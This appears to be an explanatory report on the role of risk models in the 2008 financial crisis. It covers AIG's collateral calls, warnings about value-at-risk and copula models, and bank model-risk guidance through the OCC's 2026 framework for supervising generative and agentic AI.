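AIG's models showed no defaults on the bonds it had insured. Goldman's executives rightly considered this irrelevant, because the contracts required AIG to post collateral when the bonds' market value fell, even if the bonds never defaulted.

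The size of the demand was harder to settle because the tranches rarely traded. Goldman had lowered its prices for them by about 10 percentage points on average. It reduced its demand to $1.2 billion within six days, which led the commission's chairman to question its pricing data. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, replied that pricing was "not a science," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Goldman Sachs execs defend pursuit of payments from AIG* (2010). Goldman has said it believed its valuations were more conservative than other firms'.

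Other evidence suggests that Goldman's prices were not absurdly low. An internal Goldman message in the records of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) compared them with a traded index of subprime securities. Goldman's new prices implied an extra yield of about 9 percentage points on the super-senior tranches, while the comparable part of the index implied 23. The index did not track the same securities, so the comparison is only a rough check.

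Viniar also testified that Goldman had been willing to sell AIG mortgage securities at Goldman's own prices. Forster did not want to buy because he thought prices could drop further, and because he knew that a purchase would force AIG to value its own positions at the same low price. If AIG had been certain of full repayment and had cash to spare, it should have welcomed the discount. Forster's second reason suggests that AIG was also trying to avoid a price that its accountants could use to value those positions.

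AIG and Goldman argued for months. When 21 executives from the two firms held a conference call on January 28, 2008, AIG had already paid Goldman $2 billion and wanted some of it back, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Quiet conflict with Goldman helped push AIG to precipice* (2010).

### What Cassano and Sullivan told investors

AIG first publicly disclosed its swaps on these CDOs on August 9, 2007. That month Cassano said it was hard to see any reasonable scenario in which AIG would end up "losing one dollar in any of those transactions." The economist Berkelmans quotes the remark in an article for the Lowy Institute.

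As a forecast of defaults, Cassano's assurance matched the unit's analysis. But Goldman had already demanded $1.8 billion in collateral, and he knew that the contracts allowed such demands. Investors had little reason to read his assurance as a statement about defaults alone. An earlier AIG filing had mentioned the risk of collateral calls only if AIG was downgraded, not if the tranches lost value.

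In December Sullivan told investors that he had "a very high level of comfort" with AIG's risk and that every transaction went through the models, according to Newser's summary of the *Journal*'s reporting. Gorton told investors that the models were "all extremely simple." Sullivan may not have known the collateral terms before July, but by December the dispute with Goldman was more than four months old. AIG later reported a loss of $11.1 billion on its swaps for the last quarter of 2007.

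The analysis Cassano and his colleagues had done with Gorton's help made them confident in the assets, so they had persuaded AIG not to write off billions in potential losses. The company was now using an estimate of eventual defaults as a reason not to record a fall in market value. Its auditors overruled Cassano in early 2008 and he agreed to leave, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Wharton finance profs role in AIG debacle* reports.

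### Cash demands in September 2008

By mid-2008 AIG had given the banks more than $13 billion in collateral. The table below uses McDonald and Paulson's figures for all the banks that had bought protection on these CDOs.

| Date in 2008 | Collateral demanded | Collateral posted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
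| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

All three major rating agencies downgraded AIG on Monday, September 15. Collateral demands rose by $8.6 billion from the previous Friday, and Société Générale accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase. AIG had to raise this money just as the downgrades made lenders less willing to supply it.

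Besides selling swaps, AIG lent out bonds that belonged to its life insurance companies, took cash as security and invested much of it in mortgage securities. Nearly all the loans lasted one month, so borrowers could soon return the bonds and ask for their cash. They withdrew $5.2 billion on September 15 alone. AIG lost about $21 billion on this business in 2008, so even a perfect model of the swaps would not have measured a large part of its need for cash.

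The Federal Reserve stepped in on September 16. Government support for AIG eventually reached a maximum of $182.3 billion.

### Would the tranches have paid in the end?

AIG's defenders argued that a shortage of cash had ruined a sound business. Econlib (2008) suggested that actual losses on the swaps might be zero. Cassano told the commission in 2010 that there would have been "few, if any, realized losses" if the bailout had not ended the contracts. Sullivan blamed mark-to-market accounting before Congress, according to Institutional Investor's *The Fall of AIG*.

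McDonald and Paulson tested this defense by following the securities after the rescue. In late 2008 Maiden Lane III, a company that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had set up, bought most of the CDOs that AIG had insured. It paid $29.3 billion, or 47 percent of face value. It then collected $17.1 billion in interest and principal and sold what remained for $22.6 billion, for a total gain of about 35 percent. This supports part of Cassano's case, because the CDOs returned more than their late-2008 prices implied.

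But the CDOs did not pay in full. By October 2014, 59 percent of the securities had suffered write-downs, totaling $9.9 billion, or 12 percent of their original face value. More than a third of that face value was still outstanding, so the total could rise further.

The researchers estimated the $9.9 billion from the assets in each pool because CDO issuers do not report such losses before a CDO matures. The figure covers the whole of each security, including any part that Maiden Lane III did not buy, so AIG's share would have been somewhat smaller, though still far above zero. At a fee of 0.1 percent, AIG would have needed about 120 years of fee income to cover the full amount.

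Still, $9.9 billion is less than a third of the $33.2 billion that AIG wrote down on ABS CDOs during the crisis. AIG had about $96 billion of capital at the end of 2007 and could probably have absorbed such a loss over several years. But it could not meet $33.9 billion of collateral demands by mid-September 2008 while other creditors were also withdrawing cash.

AIG could have estimated the danger of collateral calls without a better forecast of defaults, using only a list of its contracts, their collateral terms and an assumed fall in price. Its executives had concluded that the tranches would eventually pay, and they took this as proof that AIG could afford to wait.

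## Warnings about risk models before 2007 and how executives received them

AIG stopped selling protection on subprime CDOs in early 2006 after one of its managers asked what the pools contained. Few other warnings before the crisis had as much effect. Critics of risk models mostly published their objections in journals or sent them to regulators. The people who warned executives directly were usually worried about bad loans, and an executive who heard that loans were getting worse could still believe that the models and ratings accounted for this.

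### Early objections to value-at-risk

In September 1995, a year after J.P. Morgan released RiskMetrics, Beder (1995) calculated value-at-risk (VaR) in eight common ways for three hypothetical portfolios. The results for the same portfolio differed significantly because they depended heavily on the data, assumptions and method. A manager who saw only one figure therefore could not tell how much it might have changed under another reasonable method.

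Beder wrote for investment professionals and considered VaR necessary but not sufficient. Banks could agree without changing anything, since many already ran stress tests alongside VaR. The next year, Hendricks found that methods that understated risk at the 99 percent level regulators used were accurate at 95 percent.

Nassim Taleb, an options trader whose employers had included Union Bank of Switzerland, wanted banks to stop using VaR in its existing form. In *Against Value-at-Risk* (Taleb 1997), part of an exchange with Philippe Jorion, he objected that nobody could estimate the probability of extreme losses well enough to put a number on them. He wanted risk managers to list what the firm would lose at specified prices, without attaching probabilities. Such a list would have shown AIG how much collateral it would owe if its tranches fell by 20 percent.

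Taleb also predicted that VaR would become "the alibi bankers will give shareholders" after a disaster. One of his rules of thumb was to beware of traders who earn a steady income, because they tend to suffer sudden ruin. By that rule, UBS's super-senior desk would have been suspect because its profits were small and regular.

Some of his other claims were much less useful to an executive. He wrote that nothing predictable can be truly harmful, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to list crisis scenarios.

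Jorion defended VaR, though he wanted to supplement it with other methods. He said its purpose was not to describe the worst possible outcome, and that calculating it forced a firm to confront its exposures and set up a proper risk department. This is a good argument if the calculation includes every large exposure, but UBS treated its super-senior tranches as adding nothing to VaR.

Sweeney (2000) reports in *Love And Options* that regulators and the heads of institutions reacted to Taleb's criticism with incredulity. Sweeney makes this remark while introducing a friendly interview and names none of them, so it is weak evidence of how any particular executive reacted.

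### Shared models and forced sales

In May 2001 seven academics and practitioners warned the Basel Committee that Basel II, its proposed new capital rules, could make crises worse (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, *An Academic Response to Basel II*, 2001). The proposals would let banks base their capital for credit risk on agency ratings or on their own internal ratings.

Their main argument was that risk models treat markets like the weather, which isn't affected by forecasts, even though market prices change when many firms act on the same forecast. Suppose ten banks each hold $10 billion of the same bonds and are at their VaR limits. The bonds fall by 3 percent, and each bank's estimate of daily volatility rises from 1 percent to 1.22 percent. Each bank now has bonds worth $9.7 billion, but its limit allows only $8.2 billion, so it has to sell about $1.5 billion. Together they sell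 about $15 billion, which pushes the price down again and raises the volatility estimate further.

One bank could sell $1.5 billion to the other nine if they had room to buy, but none has room when all ten have the same kind of limit. In simulations that Daníelsson and colleagues cite, VaR rules also kept more risk-tolerant institutions from buying when prices fell, and could cause the collapse of a market that would otherwise have survived.

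The historical examples offered as evidence against value-at-risk limits are less conclusive. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days as banks, hedge funds and companies abandoned the same trade. The fall shows the danger of crowded trades, but the traders could have rushed to sell even without such limits.

They also called heavy reliance on rating agencies misguided, because the agencies' forecasts conflicted and outsiders could hardly judge the quality of those forecasts. UBS and Citigroup trusted AAA ratings, so this objection fits their losses better than the argument about forced sales does.

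The Basel Committee's final rules, published in 2004, still relied on ratings and internal models. That year the SEC applied Basel II standards to the largest American investment banks.

Jorion examined whether capital charges for market risk had destabilized markets in 1998, and the trade press reported his answer under the headline *VAR "not to blame" for 1998 crisis, says leading academic*. He argued that the charges respond slowly to changes in VaR, but this defense doesn't cover the internal limits that can force a trading desk to sell at once. The argument still annoyed some practitioners in 2008, when *Kooky science for value-at-risk*, a letter to a trade magazine, dismissed an article on the subject as "fear-mongering."

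After the crisis began, Wood wrote in *Basel II backlash* that critics were attacking the foundations of Basel II for the first time since 2001. Daníelsson and his colleagues had attacked those foundations in 2001. One of those colleagues, Charles Goodhart, comments on the new criticism in Wood's article.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that investment managers' pay encouraged them to take risks that produced a steady income and, very rarely, a huge loss. His examples included firms that sold protection against default through credit derivatives. He also warned that banks might stop lending to one another if they did not know where losses lay.

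Rajan's paper fairly described AIG's business two years before the company's first large collateral call, although it did not name AIG or single out mortgage CDOs. Former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers told the conference where Rajan presented it that the paper's premise was misguided. Rajan was mainly criticizing pay, and a better risk model would not have addressed his criticism, because a manager who profits from a hidden risk has little reason to want a model that reveals it.

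### The correlation crisis of May 2005

A few months earlier, traders in corporate CDOs had seen their models fail. The trouble began with the popularity of mezzanine tranches, which offered investors a good return with an investment-grade rating. Investment banks sold customers products that mimicked these tranches. The banks were in effect buying default protection from those customers, and stood to lose money if its price fell.

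To reduce this exposure, the banks sold hedge funds protection on standard mezzanine tranches, which were based on lists of companies. The hedge funds sold protection on the equity tranches and earned more from it than they paid for the mezzanine protection. They sized the two positions so that if companies' credit changed generally, gains on one would offset losses on the other.

The example below uses invented figures. A fund sells protection on $10 million of an equity tranche for 5 percent a year and buys it on $30 million of a mezzanine tranche for 1 percent, earning a net $200,000 a year. Price changes are percentages of the amount insured.

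| What happens | Equity protection the fund has sold | Mezzanine protection the fund has bought | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most companies' credit worsens | Price rises 6%, loss of $600,000 | Price rises 2%, gain of $600,000 | 0 |
| Most companies' credit improves | Price falls 6%, gain of $600,000 | Price falls 2%, loss of $600,000 | 0 |
| Investors fear for one or two companies and funds rush to close the trade | Price rises 6%, loss of $600,000 | Price falls 1%, loss of $300,000 | Loss of $900,000 |

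On May 5, 2005, Standard & Poor's cut its ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. Trouble at one or two companies mainly threatens the equity tranche. In a pool of 125 equally weighted companies, if creditors recover 40 percent after a default, each default costs 0.48 percent of the pool. One default therefore destroys 16 percent of an equity tranche that covers the first 3 percent of losses, while the mezzanine tranche above it loses nothing until the seventh default.

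According to people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed, one large hedge fund then decided to close its position. To do so, it had to buy equity protection and sell mezzanine protection, which moved both prices against every other fund with the same trade. Those funds tried to get out too, which moved the prices further. Several hedge funds and some banks suffered large losses. On some days, no correlation value in the standard Gaussian copula model could reproduce the market's prices.

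A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible." A market participant interviewed in January 2007 disagreed, saying everyone knew the hedge worked only if nothing else changed. He spoke with hindsight, but his account is plausible because correlation traders' job was to bet on such changes.

### Why the scare changed so little

The models soon matched prices again, no well-known firm collapsed, and the press hardly covered the episode. Some people also made money by trusting the model over the market. David X. Li, who had introduced the copula method, told Puccetti and Scherer that he advised a trader in London to sell equity protection and buy mezzanine protection, the same trade that had just hurt the hedge funds. The trader made more than $10 million within days, which suggested to Li's desk that prices had been irrational.

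Quants proposed several new models between 2005 and 2008, but traders never agreed on a replacement. Even with a better model, a bank that switched on its own could have lost money on its hedges for years, because its rivals would still have been setting prices with the old one.

The May 2005 episode was poor preparation for 2007. It involved corporate debt and fears about a few companies, which made equity protection expensive and mezzanine protection cheap. The later crisis came from mortgages that defaulted together, and it hurt the most senior tranches. A risk manager who fully understood the earlier episode could still have thought a super-senior tranche was safe.

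That September the *Wall Street Journal* ran a front-page article about Li's formula and the investors who had lost money. In *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) quotes Li cautioning in the newspaper that "very few people understand the essence of the model." Li later said he had only been helping a reporter understand the market and had expected a sentence or two at most. A front-page story probably reached more bank executives than an academic paper, but they could not have learned from his remark which of their holdings to worry about.

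Salmon also reports that investment banks regularly asked Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, to explain the copula, and that he warned them each time that it was unsuitable for risk management or valuation. Salmon thinks banks ignored such warnings partly because the managers with the power to act could not follow arguments between quants, and partly because business was too profitable. Li remembers Duffie telling him many times that he disliked copulas but had not found a better solution, so a manager who heard both statements might reasonably have kept using the copula.

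### Warnings inside the banks

Richard Bowen supervised checks on mortgages that Citigroup bought from other lenders. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had warned the bank's risk team about bad loans as early as 2006, according to City AM's *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*. He testified that in mid-2006 about 60 percent of the mortgages were defective, meaning they broke the bank's rules or lacked required documents.

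Richard Bowen's warning was specific and early, but it concerned loans that Citigroup bought and mostly resold, not the super-senior tranches that caused its largest losses. To see the connection, someone had to infer that poor checks at one lender probably meant poor checks elsewhere, including on the mortgages behind AAA tranches. Bowen's email to Robert Rubin in November 2007 came too late to prevent those losses.

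Citigroup's managers had also received advice to expand. Thomas Maheras told the commission that the bank increased its mortgage and CDO business after commissioning a study from a leading consulting firm. The study gave executives a respectable reason to discount an underwriter's objection.

Li's own team raised a similar alarm about loans. It calculated that if default rates on new subprime mortgages continued, certain indexed mortgage bonds should cost 30 or 40 cents on the dollar, though they still traded near full value. Li says the knowledge stayed within a small group. He adds that UBS employed Laurie Goodman, one of the industry's top-ranked mortgage analysts, and still had some of the largest losses. Li gave this account in 2018 and did not say what Goodman had told her superiors, so the UBS example shows only that having expertise in a bank does not guarantee that its leaders will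 use it.

Executives at Lehman Brothers overrode warnings from the firm's own risk measures rather than deferring to them. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had exceeded its risk limits, raised them, and left large property and private equity investments out of its stress tests. In 2007 the firm replaced its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, who had opposed some of its risk-taking. Valukas considered the decisions to take more risk to be within the executives' business judgment.

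Other disputes had little to do with models. Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had lost his job after warning that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied this and cited a review by the accounting firm KPMG. Merrill Lynch's removal of Jeff Kronthal is also hard to interpret.

### The 2009 House hearing

In September 2009 a House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on the role of risk models in the crisis. Its chairman, Brad Miller, said that quants had built models that convinced their "less scientifically and technologically adept bosses" that their products were infallibly safe. The hearing record, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The Risks of Financial Modeling* (2009), includes testimony from people with very different stakes in how the models were judged. They included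 Nassim Taleb, a principal at the investment firm Universa, and Gregg Berman, who ran the risk business at RiskMetrics Group, the company that had grown out of J.P. Morgan's VaR system.

Taleb and James Rickards, an executive at a research firm, rejected the statistical basis of VaR. Berman defended models as tools whose users had to understand their limits. Richard Bookstaber, who had overseen risk at Salomon Brothers and Morgan Stanley, also considered VaR useful alongside other methods. The next day, he wrote in *The Risks of Financial Modeling* (Bookstaber, 2009) that he and Taleb had disagreed in some areas but broadly presented the same message.

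Despite the 1997 exchange, Taleb agreed with VaR's defenders that the measure revealed little about extreme losses. They disagreed about how executives would use an imperfect number. Taleb thought it encouraged people to take more risk. The hedge fund manager David Einhorn, quoted in The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), made the same charge, comparing VaR to an air bag that works except in an accident. If Taleb and Einhorn were right, telling executives about VaR's limits would not be enough, since the number would reassure them anyway.

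American Banker's *Don't Blame Crisis on Risk Models* responded that no major financial institution, regulator or legislator had foreseen house prices falling by 20 to 70 percent, and that an analysis cannot fully represent risk if it leaves out risky positions. The point about omitted positions describes UBS well. The failure to foresee the fall in prices is less persuasive as an excuse, because a bank could have tested for such a fall without expecting it.

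### Did executives ignore clear warnings?

The public warnings clearly described the weaknesses of models, but none included advice to banks to sell their super-senior tranches, and most were meant for other audiences.

| Warning | Main audience | What it implied someone should do |
|---|---|---|
| Beder, 1995 | Investment professionals | Avoid relying on a single VaR method |
| Taleb, 1997 | Derivatives traders and risk managers | Suspend VaR and list losses in specified scenarios |
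| Daníelsson and colleagues, 2001 | The Basel Committee | Stop basing capital rules on VaR and ratings |
| Rajan, 2005 | Central bankers | Change how investment managers are paid |
| Li, 2005 | Newspaper readers | Learn what the model does before trusting it |
| Bowen, 2006–07 | Citigroup's risk staff, then senior executives | Fix the checks on purchased mortgages |

Timing also made the warnings easy to dismiss. An executive who read Taleb in 1997 saw some support for him in 1998, when LTCM nearly failed. But for almost nine years after that, UBS's losses never exceeded its VaR. The selling in May 2005 looked like a false alarm to anyone who bought during it.

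Nobody can calculate how often warnings were false alarms from the ones people remember, because the crisis determined which ones they remembered. Salmon says the damage was foreseen and cites the quant Paul Wilmott, who wrote in 1998 that financial correlations are "notoriously unstable." Wilmott's statement was true, but it would have been equally true if house prices had kept rising. Dated documents such as Taleb's reply and the letter to the Basel Committee do not depend on anyone's memory. Bowen, Duffie and Li described their private warnings after the losses, when each had reason to remember having been right.

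Still, a high rate of false alarms would not have justified ignoring the warnings. Citigroup's write-downs on ABS CDOs were about 63 times what its CDO business brought in during that business's best year. At that ratio, giving up the business would have made sense if the chance of such a loss exceeded 1 in 63, or about 1.6 percent, a year. An executive who knew the size of the position could have thought the critics were probably wrong and still cut it.

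## Firms that questioned their models, and the rules on model use written since

Goldman Sachs began to cut its mortgage exposure in December 2006, although it had not concluded that its models were wrong. Its mortgage business had lost money ten trading days in a row. The losses were small, but the firm's chief financial officer, David Viniar, thought the pattern justified a meeting.

### Ten losing days at Goldman Sachs

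On December 14 Viniar met about fifteen people, including risk managers and senior traders. As he later told The New York Times, they spent three hours going through a thick report of the firm's positions. They looked at value-at-risk (VaR) and other models, and the traders said they felt the mortgage market was likely to get worse. Viniar told them to reduce the risk by selling or hedging mortgage securities. In an email the next day, he called the firm's position in an index of subprime securities reasonable but too big, and accepted that shrinking it might cost money.

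Ten losing days in a row are weak statistical evidence. A desk that is equally likely to gain or lose on any day has about an 11 percent chance of such a run within a year, so a firm with dozens of desks should expect several. A VaR backtest would have missed the run because it counts only losses larger than VaR. Goldman also compared each business's daily profit or loss with what its models implied, and a three-hour meeting was a quick way to follow up a discrepancy.

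This check worked only because Goldman revalued its mortgage securities every day. Citigroup generally kept its super-senior tranches at face value until mid-2007, so it could not have recorded ten days of losses on them however bad the market became.

MacKenzie and Spears suggest another reason for Goldman's early exit. Other banks and the rating agencies estimated default probabilities from past mortgage defaults, while Goldman estimated them from market prices. If protection on a security costs 2 percent a year, and the security would be worthless after a default, the price implies a default probability of about 2 percent a year, ignoring any extra payment for bearing risk. If the cost doubles, the estimate doubles the same day, whereas a model based on past defaults doesn't change until more borrowers stop paying.

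They offer this only as a hypothesis that may explain part of the decision, because lawsuits against Goldman kept them from interviewing the people involved. The daily losses could have prompted the meeting whichever model the firm used. Prices would also have given little warning while most investors still trusted the ratings.

Goldman went on to bet that mortgage securities would fall. Senate investigators reported in 2011 that its net bet against them had peaked at nearly $14 billion in 2007, so the firm was seeking profit as well as safety. It also did not always deal openly with its customers. In 2010 it paid $550 million to settle a case over a CDO. The hedge fund Paulson & Co. had helped choose the CDO's contents while betting against it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that Goldman acknowledged its marketing materials were incomplete.

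The rescue of AIG also helped Goldman, because the banks that had bought protection from AIG recovered the full face value of the CDOs that the government bought. Goldman's losses were therefore small only partly because of its good judgment in December 2006.

### J.P. Morgan, PIMCO and the hedge funds

J.P. Morgan had helped develop super-senior tranches, and its experience made it wary of using them for mortgages. In *Fool's Gold* (2009), the journalist Gillian Tett describes how the bank's derivatives team tried them on mortgages in the late 1990s. The team could not find enough data to estimate how the loans would default together if house prices fell across the country, so it did few such deals afterward. When executives later asked why rivals were earning so much from CDOs, the staff could not see how the business was profitable once they counted the cost of the super-senior risk.

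JPMorgan Chase collected payments from mortgage borrowers. According to a 2008 article in *Fortune*, its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, learned in October 2006 that late payments on subprime loans were rising quickly and told the head of securitized products to sell. Citigroup also received warnings about bad loans that year, but its leaders did not connect the warnings with the AAA tranches on its books.

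These accounts rely partly on people at J.P. Morgan who spoke after events had made them look wise. The bank wrote down only $1.3 billion on ABS CDOs, which is firmer evidence that it had largely stayed out of the business but doesn't show why.

The investment firm PIMCO, which ran one of the largest CDO management businesses in the United States, announced that it would take on no new deals, partly because the mortgages were getting worse. Scott Simon, a managing director at PIMCO, told an industry conference that the rating agencies' methods were too lenient, especially for new types of loans with little or no payment history. Armand Pastine of Maxim Group, a rival manager, called it "a cop-out" to leave a profitable business for moral reasons. All eight of Maxim's mortgage CDOs later defaulted on interest payments or fell to junk ratings.

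Some hedge funds questioned the credit ratings and bet against the rated securities. Sihan Shu of Paulson & Co. told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that each mortgage security already contained loans from much the same mix of states. Combining many of these securities in a CDO left the mix unchanged, so he saw little diversification, and he did not need the rating agencies' software to make this argument.

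A hedge fund could act on such doubts more easily than a bank. It paid a known premium for protection and stood to gain many times that amount, while a bank that left the CDO business immediately gave up fees and market share. Even so, PIMCO and J.P. Morgan accepted the loss of business.

### What supervisors found at eleven firms

The Senior Supervisors Group's 2008 report compared eleven large banks and securities firms from the start of the crisis to the end of 2007. The supervisors did not name the firms but described how those that avoided large losses differed from the rest.

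Managers at the more successful firms shared information across businesses. Some spotted the danger as early as mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge at a reasonable price. At other firms, staff in one business might know that mortgages were deteriorating while another business kept adding exposure to them.

The better performers also built their own expertise in valuing complex securities instead of relying on ratings. Some sold a small part of a holding to find out what buyers would pay. For example, if a bank with $10 billion of super-senior tranches had offered $50 million of them and the best bid had been 90 percent of face value, the sale would have lost $5 million and revealed a possible loss of $1 billion on the whole position. A bank that wanted to keep reporting its tranches at par therefore had a reason to avoid test sales.

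Firms with smaller losses charged their businesses for the cash and capital those businesses might need in a crisis, which made large, low-yielding holdings less attractive. UBS, by contrast, charged every business the same favorable rate. Managers at the firms with smaller losses also compared several measures of risk, including gross and net positions, and changed a model's assumptions when markets changed. Firms with larger losses tended to depend on a few measures and leave the assumptions alone.

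When the supervisors drew up this comparison, they already knew which firms had lost money, and eleven firms are too few to separate the effects of individual practices. A firm with good controls might also have had a smaller mortgage business for unrelated reasons. Still, the practices address specific failures at UBS, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which makes it more plausible that they helped.

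### Did powerful risk officers make banks safer?

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested a related idea on a larger sample in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They scored more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score reflected whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also reflected how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

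Their main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average return on a bank's shares during the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. This is an expected shortfall for shareholders. Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk during it, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk in the next.

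The results cannot prove that giving a risk officer more power makes a bank safer. A cautious board may choose both safe investments and a well-paid risk officer, so appointing such an officer at a reckless bank might achieve little. Following the same banks over time helps account for lasting differences between them, but not for a change of leadership that alters both a bank's strategy and its controls. The results could also understate the officer's effect, since a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger risk officer first.

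Citigroup's chief risk officer had regular access to the chief executive, Charles Prince, but Prince still did not get a second opinion because the risk department shared the traders' belief that super-senior tranches were safe.

### Effective challenge

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its central idea was effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed. Under the guidance, these challengers needed incentives to find faults, the competence to recognize them and enough influence to make others act.

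All three conditions matter. UBS's risk controllers were separate from the traders but lacked detailed information about the mortgages. Lehman's chief risk officer objected to some of the firm's risk-taking, but the firm replaced her.

The guidance asked banks to validate their models, generally through people who had not built or used them and had no stake in the result. Reviewers were to check whether a model's theory, data and assumptions made sense, monitor whether it still suited current conditions, and compare its output with actual outcomes.

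Comparing a model's output with actual outcomes could not replace reviewing its assumptions. UBS's hedges covered only the first few percent of losses, but a model that treated them as complete could still match past results. A reviewer therefore also had to ask what would happen if losses exceeded that level.

Regulators also expected banks to keep an inventory of their models, listing each model's purpose, limits and validation record. A good inventory can reveal assumptions that several models share, such as the one common to Citigroup's stress tests.

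Reviewers validating a new VaR model at J.P. Morgan soon missed a basic error. The bank's Chief Investment Office adopted the model in January 2012, and it roughly halved the unit's reported risk. The reviewers had approved it despite knowing that staff copied data between spreadsheets by hand. The bank's own inquiry later found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent, instead of 2 ÷ 5, or 40 percent.

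The unit lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that year. The lower VaR produced by the error made it easier to keep a position that was already breaching limits, though the error did not cause the losses by itself. J.P. Morgan had been cautious about mortgages, but that evidently did not stop it from relying on a convenient model in another business.

### The Basel Committee's changes

The Basel Committee's 2013 principles on risk data and reporting addressed the problem of missing information. They called on large banks to add up their exposures across the whole group accurately, and quickly in a crisis, and to give boards reports they could understand. Citigroup had struggled to do this with its CDOs.

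The world's most important banks had until January 2016 to comply. In 2023 the committee reviewed 31 of them and found that only two fully met all the principles. Old computer systems were partly to blame, but a decade of slow progress also suggests that many boards had not made compliance a priority.

The committee also decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall in the capital rules for trading. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5 percent of cases, and banks estimate it using a period of market stress. If losses are normally distributed, it equals 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 2.33 for a 99 percent VaR. Unlike VaR, it reflects the size of the rarest losses.

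Expected shortfall still depends on the bank's estimate of how likely those losses are. For securities such as CDO tranches, the committee went further and barred banks from using their own models to set trading capital. Banks must instead use a formula set by regulators, which can also be wrong but which a trading desk cannot adjust to make a position look safer.

These changes took a long time to reach banks. The committee published the new trading rules in 2016, revised them in 2019, and later moved their start date to January 2023. The European Union and Britain then postponed their versions to 2027, and Britain allowed another year for banks' internal models. American regulators did not adopt the version they proposed in 2023.

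### American guidance after April 2026

On April 17, 2026, American regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea that models should face effective challenge from people with the expertise, independence and standing to bring about change, but it gives banks more freedom in how they achieve this.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
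|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks of all sizes | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex methods of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Timing of reviews | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people who did not build or use the model | The rigor of the review matters more than where the reviewers sit |
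| Model inventory | Something banks should have | A common industry practice |

The new guidance also states that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. SR 11-7 was not law either, but examiners used it to criticize banks. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. In September 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a definition of that term and standards for when examiners may issue formal warnings, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

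The case for flexibility is reasonable, because a small bank's loan model does not need the same scrutiny as a global bank's trading model, and annual reviews can become a formality. American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* praises the regulators for recognizing that avoiding models also carries risk. But before the 2008 crisis, UBS and Citigroup already had discretion over how rigorously to test positions they considered safe. A bank that wrongly classifies a model as unimportant may now have less reason to discover its mistake.

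### Rules for AI used as an advisor

The April guidance applies to machine-learning models such as those that score loan applications. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with limited supervision. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for public comment on banks' use of such systems.

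Even without this exclusion, an AI system's advice to an executive might not count as a model's output. The guidance covers methods that produce quantitative estimates, so it applies more clearly to a forecast of loan losses than to a written recommendation to enter a new market.

Commentators disagree about the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that the exclusion leaves bankers to settle many concerns about AI themselves. The more favorable article says that existing duties still apply and that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. Examiners have continued to ask about AI use. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that they were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. By October they were also asking whether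 people remained involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

On November 4, 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI. It calls the technology "Super Intelligence," the Trump administration's term for AI, which here does not mean a system smarter than people. The OCC (2026) lists uses such as credit decisions, risk management and market activities. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework fills part of the gap the April guidance left but creates no new requirements for banks.

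The OCC accepts that ordinary validation may not be enough for systems that give varying answers, change often or depend on another company's model. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the OCC's suggested tests, which include checking for false statements and for different responses to similar prompts.

Under the OCC's framework, examiners are to judge an AI system by the possible consequences of its use rather than its technical complexity. The framework has four illustrative risk levels. The lowest is for systems that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). The highest is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or the bank's finances. A simple program that can start payments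 may therefore pose more risk than an advanced one that only helps staff draft documents.
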